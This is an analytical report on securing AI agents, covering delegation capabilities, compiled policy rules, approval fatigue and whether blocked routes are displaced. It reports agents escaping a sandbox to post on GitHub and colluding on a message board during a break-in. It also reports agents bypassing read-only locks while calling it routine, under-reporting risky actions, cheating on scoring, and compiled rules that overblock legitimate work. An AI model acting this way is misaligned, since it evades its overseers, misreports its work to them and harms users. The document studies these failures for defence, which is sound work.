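The agent may delegate part of the job, such as asking a second agent to format the Q3 summary. If the second agent gets all of the first one's permissions, an instruction hidden in the document can cause the second agent to use the mailbox.

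Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, address this with capabilities limited to a purpose. Each grant of permission specifies who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it allows, where the data may go and how many more times the holder may delegate. A trusted program creates the first grant from the user's request. An agent can then pass on a grant *c* from its own grant *p* only if

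data(*c*) ⊆ data(*p*), operations(*c*) ⊆ operations(*p*), destinations(*c*) ⊆ destinations(*p*), depth(*c*) < depth(*p*)

where depth is the number of delegations left. The new purpose must also be the same as the old one or narrower. Software outside the models checks every action against the grant.

In the example, the first agent could read the Q3 figures and email the manager, while the formatter could only rewrite the text and return it. An instruction to send the figures to a stranger would fail because the formatter's grant doesn't include that destination. The formatter also couldn't create a third agent with a wider grant. If the user cancelled the task, the formatter's grant would end, even if it was still waiting to start.

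Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 45 attacked workflows, nine of each of five kinds. Data leaked in 38 of them without protection and in 9 with it, and the agents completed all 45 matching legitimate workflows. DelegateGuard failed on all nine code review attacks, where the agent has to post a comment that outsiders can read, and no other attack leaked data. The 20% leak rate therefore depends on how many workflows in the test have a public outlet, and it could be much higher or lower at a real company.

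The researchers prove that no check based only on the agent's identity, the purpose, the data's label, the operation and the destination can close the gap. A harmless review comment and one containing a secret can match on all five, so the check must allow both or refuse both. A monitor that read the content caught every leak but wrongly blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because it could not tell a proper disclosure from a leak.

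In scripted runs, a simple list of approved destinations had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard. In ten other cases, an agent tried either to send the wrong data to an approved destination or to act after the user had cancelled the task. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all. For a company whose agents seldom delegate, the list may be good enough.

Both depend on somebody choosing the destinations well. When the researchers added one outside address to the first grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

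### Who writes the rules

Companies already have written policies, and a language model can turn them into rules. Yu and colleagues built a system, Nomos, that does this and then uses ordinary software to check the rules for faults. A model with 26 billion parameters proposed 79 rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's, both taken from a customer service benchmark. Nomos had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retailer rules because of structural defects.

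For example, the retailer's policy tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even look up a flight's status. In a separate trial with all of Nomos's checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

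A rule can also be well formed but mean the wrong thing. Given an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. The rule passed the structural checks, and Yu and colleagues found the mistake only by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

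With the repaired rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share that broke the retailer's policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers checked calls against rules they had written by hand, so breaking a policy clause missing from those rules didn't count as a violation.

A system called Progent takes a riskier approach by having the agent's own model write a new policy for each request. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. In two model families, the larger models did worse because they followed injected instructions more often and their policies did not make up for it.

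#### Legitimate work refused

Nomos also compiled rules for a simulated bank, one of which allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. The gate refused every attempt to pay the attacker. It also refused a legitimate payment when a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could have changed that number, and the gate had no way to check. Without attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of the banking tasks, down from 79.2%, but with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

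The drop in legitimate tasks completed was much larger for workplace messaging. One of Nomos's rules there never took effect because it checked for an argument that the tool did not have. Repairing it cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule blocked messages to targets that the user had not named, but people often ask an agent to message someone whose details it has to look up, such as "my manager".

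Even under a strict rule, an injected instruction could get the agent to pay someone the user had paid before, which happened in 8 of 288 attacked banking runs. In a test with a second model, the agent made four payments of $10,000 to a known payee when the user had only asked a question.

### Asking a person

When the software can't tell what the user wants, it can ask. One version of IntentFlow does this, and Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, asks whenever the request doesn't state a recipient. Asking only helps if people read the question. Anthropic found a 93% approval rate among Claude Code users, which suggests that many did not, but most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove it.

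Some studies offer more direct evidence of fatigue. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by agents. Of those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more often over time, and the effort they put into comments pointed more to habit than to justified trust.

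Some permission prompts would not help even an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A report of the effects, like the one Caper gives its approving model, would at least give people a basis for deciding.

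#### An experiment with standing rules

People could instead set rules in advance, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

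People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything.

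Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the people with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't show why. No real money or messages were at stake, and some of the extra actions were welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone let the agent do. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the group with rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

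The result still matters for any design that relies on a person's approval. IntentFlow's version with confirmation sent 40 of the 50 trusted but unauthorized values to the user, and Ameur and colleagues counted all 40 as blocked. If real users approved 40% of those, as Yan's participants did when they reviewed every action, 16 of the 50 attacks would succeed. This is only a rough estimate, because people may be better at noticing a wrong address than an unnecessary purchase.

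#### What approval still does

Prompts can still be useful. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* that letting coding agents skip approval raised the share of successful attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%, although they also completed more of their tasks. The experiment compared software settings, so it provides little evidence about how a tired person would answer. Approval rates may also understate how closely people supervise. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

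The most promising change is to narrow what "Always Allow" covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which a standing approval applies only within a stated scope, such as emails to addresses at one company. People granted these approvals 3.5 times as often as the usual unlimited kind. Such an approval is close to a capability, since it specifies both an operation and its permitted targets.

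### Checks that helped agents finish

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where a company does not have to give up useful work for safety, although the results so far suggest that it does. They used the same airline benchmark as Yu and colleagues. Its tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they studied, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

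The researchers added four simple checks in ordinary code, which read the database before the agent changed anything. One tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. If a check blocked a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The much stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

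Blocking a forbidden change helped because the change would have made the task fail. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The check used the booking record, so the false information didn't affect it. With the checks, the agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly, and results improved slightly without it. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, so the checks may work less well on new ones. Nomos's rules also raised the single-attempt success rate on the airline tasks, from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that gain could be chance.

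The cancellation check could be this accurate because the database contained the fare, the date and the insurance. Nomos's messaging rule, which blocked so much legitimate work, depended on whether the user wanted a particular person to get a message, and often no record shows this.

The benchmark's retail tools already reject many forbidden changes. Adding similar checks in front of them did not improve the success rate, which went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the tools already enforce the policy, Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out the extra checks, or writing any missing rules into the tools.

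## When a blocked route is replaced

The airline checks apply to a cancellation however the agent arrived at it. Often nobody has built a check like that, and a company blocks one route because it can do so today. How much this achieves depends on what the blocked person or program does next. Criminologists use the word displacement for the movement of blocked activity to another route, target or method. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

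1. The aim survives the block.
2. Another route reaches the same effect.
3. The actor can find that route.
4. Using it costs less than the aim is worth to the actor.

If all four premises are true, the block mostly moves the activity to another route, but an actor for whom any one is false stops. People tend to assert that the activity will move without checking the premises, each of which is a factual claim that is sometimes false.

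### Whether the aim survives

A language model's aim is just the result its actions keep working toward. OpenAI describes a clear case involving the long-running model whose access it suspended in 2026. OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's public instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox restricted outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions, found one and posted the results.

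Earlier models did not find a way through and gave up on the GitHub part, so the sandbox had looked adequate partly because the models inside it stopped trying. One episode can't show how often this happens, but it does show another way a control can weaken without anyone changing it. OpenAI put a more persistent model behind the same barrier, whereas in the earlier examples someone added a new route.

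OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

Agents seem especially likely to keep pursuing an aim when they are given a task that nobody can solve. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part, according to OpenAI's technical report. The two findings overlap, because agents also reason for longer on tasks they can't solve.

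A block can make a task impossible. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the files. In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the site offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. The training process rewarded this, which makes similar behavior more likely.

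Anyone who blocks a route should check whether the agent can still do its job without it. If it can't, the agent needs an acceptable way to report that. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

#### Telling the agent that the block is deliberate

An agent that gets a plain error message has to guess whether it has hit a fault or a rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how much this matters by cutting off 100 real coding sessions partway through and having models continue them. One model played the user and the computer, while the model under test continued as the coding agent. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only.

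GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. In one run, Kimi K3 tried six ways around it. In one session, Terra tried to restore its permission to write to the file, failed, and then found and removed a second lock. It described these steps as routine repairs and never asked the user about them.

Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek did not get around the protection in any of the 100 sessions. Kimi K3 still got around it in 13. In one of these, it wrote "I need to work around it" after calling the rule a hard constraint.

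| Model | Bypassed the lock, no rule | Bypassed the lock, with rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 to 94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 87 to 94 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The zeros mean that no agent bypassed the lock. Some agents may have found a permitted way to do the job instead of stopping and reporting the problem. The files and error messages were simulated, and each model had only one attempt per session. Even so, the drop is much larger than most effects of written rules described earlier, probably because this rule named the exact obstacle the agent would meet.

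So the first premise is often false for a well-instructed agent. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident read the message board, reasoned that the others were doing something unethical, and declined to join, so the premise was false even for them.

### Whether there is another route, and who finds it

Sometimes no other route exists. An agent may look for one anyway, and do harm while looking.

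Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple jobs and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing web page or file, or a denied permission. No attacker was involved. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs with an error (64.8%), the agent did at least one thing the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as getting around an access control, emailing a stranger or reporting results it didn't have. The agents disclosed only about half of these actions in their final reports.

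In one run, an agent using GPT-5.2 had to read a text file on a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site. It tried search engines until one temporarily blocked it, then tried an archive of old web pages. Next it found the researcher's GitHub account, collected every text file there and read them all. One file held a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

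The software around the model greatly affected how it behaved when the web page was missing. GPT-5 searched far beyond its task in 83 of 120 runs with the agent system HAL, 49 with Magentic-One, 18 with OpenAI's Codex and none with Claw Code. A company that wants less of this searching can try changing the agent's software before it changes the model. Claw Code still behaved unsafely in another way, weakening the security of its web connections in 37 of its 120 runs.

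These rates describe how agents respond to obstacles, not how often they defeat controls, because a missing page isn't a safeguard. Most of the runs also used GPT-5, which was old by late 2026, and newer models could be better or worse. Jha and colleagues found that five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behavior, including unnecessary searching and getting around restrictions on websites, became steadily more common in more capable OpenAI models.

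#### One agent's discovery

An agent can learn a route from another agent instead of finding it itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident while working on OpenAI's premises, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used a message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. During the busiest stretch, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

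A little probability explains why sharing matters so much. If each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of finding a new route, and they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the route, and their searches are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. Copies of the same model probably try many of the same things, so the real chance would be lower. On average, only about one agent gets through if the agents can't communicate, but all 1,200 may if they can. Preventing communication is therefore still useful when the route remains open, because it keeps one agent's discovery from spreading to the others.

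### What another attempt costs

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, the average run cost between $0.18 and $2.38, depending on the model. An error made a run two to three times as long. If fees rise in proportion to length, looking for another route costs a few dollars at most. By contrast, a burglar who finds a street well guarded has to travel, learn an unfamiliar area and risk arrest.

The company running the agent pays these fees too, not the agent itself, and the agent continues until something in its training, instructions or budget stops it. The agent may also be wrong about what the result is worth. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not improve their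 scores.

An agent has no natural reason to stop trying, so the company has to give it one. Jha and colleagues suggest ending a run when it takes far more steps than its task normally needs, because runs with unsafe actions were longer on average than other runs with errors. This would also stop some agents that were about to solve the problem properly. A half-hour limit on attempts to reach a blocked site would have stopped the GitHub posting, if OpenAI's software could have recognized those attempts.

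### How often blocked crime moves

Researchers have studied displacement for decades among people, and their findings are the best reason to doubt that blocking a route is usually futile.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, and concluded that displacement was the exception. Sometimes crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not covered. The counts come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* and are of separate examinations, because many of the evaluations looked for displacement in several ways.

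| What could have changed | Examinations | Found displacement | Found a spillover benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved elsewhere, and on average the projects prevented more than they displaced. For example, when New York and Los Angeles tightened security around cash machines in the early 1990s, the related crimes fell, and researchers found no sign that the criminals had turned to robbing banks.

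The 26% is the share of examinations that found some displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. Some displacement also goes undetected, for instance when offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up internet fraud.

The overall figures also come mostly from studies of place, where spillover benefits were most common. A change of method is the closest equivalent to an agent changing its route. Evaluators looked for a change of method only 49 times, and they found displacement nearly twice as often as a benefit.

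#### Later evidence

Later reviews of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime, also found that nearby areas tended to benefit. But *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), a large study in Bogotá, found that when the city increased policing and services on some streets, crime mostly seemed to move to neighboring ones. The results in a 2019 version of the paper ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% to 3%.

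Property crime moved most easily. Violent crime may not have moved, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. They interpret this to mean that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. That fits the first premise, since a thief still wants money the next day.

In suicide prevention, a barrier that only delays someone can save a life, because a suicidal crisis often passes. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of barriers and similar restrictions at places where people had repeatedly died by suicide. Deaths at those places fell by 91%, with no clear increase elsewhere. Total suicides by the same method fell by 23%.

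The evidence about suicides by all methods is weaker. In the six studies that measured them, the total fell by 3%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. In Australia, such places account for only about 1% of suicides, so even preventing every suicide there would barely change the national total. The same research group's earlier analysis, which covered fewer studies, found some increase at other sites, though smaller than the reduction.

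*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reports that a bridge in Auckland lost its barrier in 1996 and got a new one in 2003. Deaths there rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year while the barrier was missing, then fell to zero, but the city's total by that method did not change. People may have gone elsewhere, though with so few deaths a year, chance could also have hidden a real reduction. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, looked at 20 reviews and found good evidence for several kinds of restriction, although they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

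### Whether this applies to software

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes displacement to the offender's motivation, familiarity with other places and methods, and nearby opportunities. These factors closely match the first three premises. Most offenders are opportunists who know a few places and methods. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one.

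Having to learn a new method hinders a coding agent much less than a burglar, because the agent already knows many commands that do the same thing and can try another in seconds. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries within hours, whereas knowledge spreads slowly among burglars.

The spillover benefits may not extend to AI agents either. They arise partly because offenders hear about a crackdown, don't know how far it extends and become more cautious. An agent with no memory of earlier runs can't learn caution from them unless its developer trains it on what happened. Training can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that produced the model that drove the Hugging Face incident, after some cheating had earned rewards.

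The defender has an advantage when the harm is accidental. The four premises describe an actor who wants the harmful effect, but in an accident the harm is a side effect of something else. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, not to destroy customer records. If Railway had refused the deletion, the agent might well have tried something else, but most other ways to fix a credential mismatch don't involve deleting a database. One of Lim and Neo's Kimi K3 runs unlocked the protected file, reread the rule, left the file unchanged and put the new code in a file it could edit.

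The research on crime is therefore a reasonable guide to accidents and casual misuse, but a poor guide to a persistent agent with an impossible task or a determined organization, such as the resellers who kept replacing banned Claude accounts. Grok's users are somewhere in between, because they only had to open another app but had to care enough to do it.

### How much a block prevents

Suppose 100 attempts would all succeed without a control, and the control blocks 90 of them. If people retry 60% of the blocked attempts by another route, that makes 54 retries. If 80% of those succeed, that adds about 43 successes to the 10 attempts that the control never stopped, for a total of about 53. The control therefore prevents about 47 successes, even though it blocks 90 attempts.

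If *b* is the number of attempts blocked, *r* the share that try again and *s* the share of those that succeed, then

attempts prevented = *b*(1 − *rs*)

The product *rs* is the share of the blocked activity that successfully moves to another route, here 48%. The numbers are invented, but varying them shows which ones matter.

| Case | Blocked | Try again | Then succeed | Succeed in all | Prevented |
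|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 60% | 80% | 53 | 47 |
| Few try again | 90 | 20% | 80% | 24 | 76 |
| Other routes are difficult | 90 | 60% | 20% | 21 | 79 |
| Almost everyone finds another route | 90 | 95% | 95% | 91 | 9 |
| A nearly perfect block | 99 | 60% | 80% | 49 | 51 |

Improving the block from 90 to 99 attempts, which might take a lot of engineering, prevents only about five more actions. Reducing the share that try again from 60% to 50% prevents about seven more. For agents, a sentence explaining that the block is deliberate might reduce that share by much more, judging by Lim and Neo's results.

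The row for difficult routes assumes that everyone who tries again does so only once, but a persistent agent may try ten times. If each try has a 20% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The number of successes then rises from 21 to 58. Persistence therefore makes a large difference to controls that looked adequate with earlier models.

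A company that watches only the blocked route will count 90 refusals and conclude that its control is 90% effective. To learn that 53 attempts succeeded, it has to count every time the effect occurs, including through other routes.

The calculation also assumes that each success adds to the harm. This is roughly true of fraudulent payments or abusive pictures, where preventing 47 out of 100 spares a lot of people. But a secret is out after the first disclosure, so if 100 agents are all trying to reveal the same password, a block that lets 53 succeed prevents almost none of the harm.

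### When a channel is still worth blocking

A control on a channel can work well when there are few routes to an action and someone keeps a complete list of them, as Railway could with its two ways of deleting a volume. But nobody can list every route open to an agent that can run any shell command.

Blocking a route can also work when switching to another is difficult. After Britain adopted chip cards, thieves with equipment for copying cards needed different skills and contacts to commit fraud online. With AI agents, a company usually has to make switching difficult itself. It can limit the number of steps an agent can take, keep agents from sharing storage, and give each one a credential that would not work on the other routes.

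In an emergency, a crude block may be the only measure available in time, as when OpenAI cut off its research sandboxes after the Hugging Face break-in. By 23 July, OpenAI had also shut down nearly all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stopping the agents themselves also blocks routes that nobody has discovered yet, but it stops all their useful work too.

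In the remaining case, the action happens where the defender can't put a check, as when another company trains a model on Claude's answers. Banning accounts still has some value there, but the number of accounts banned is a poor measure of whether the bans are working. Anthropic would learn more by estimating the total volume of copying before and after the bans, across all the accounts and platforms it can see.
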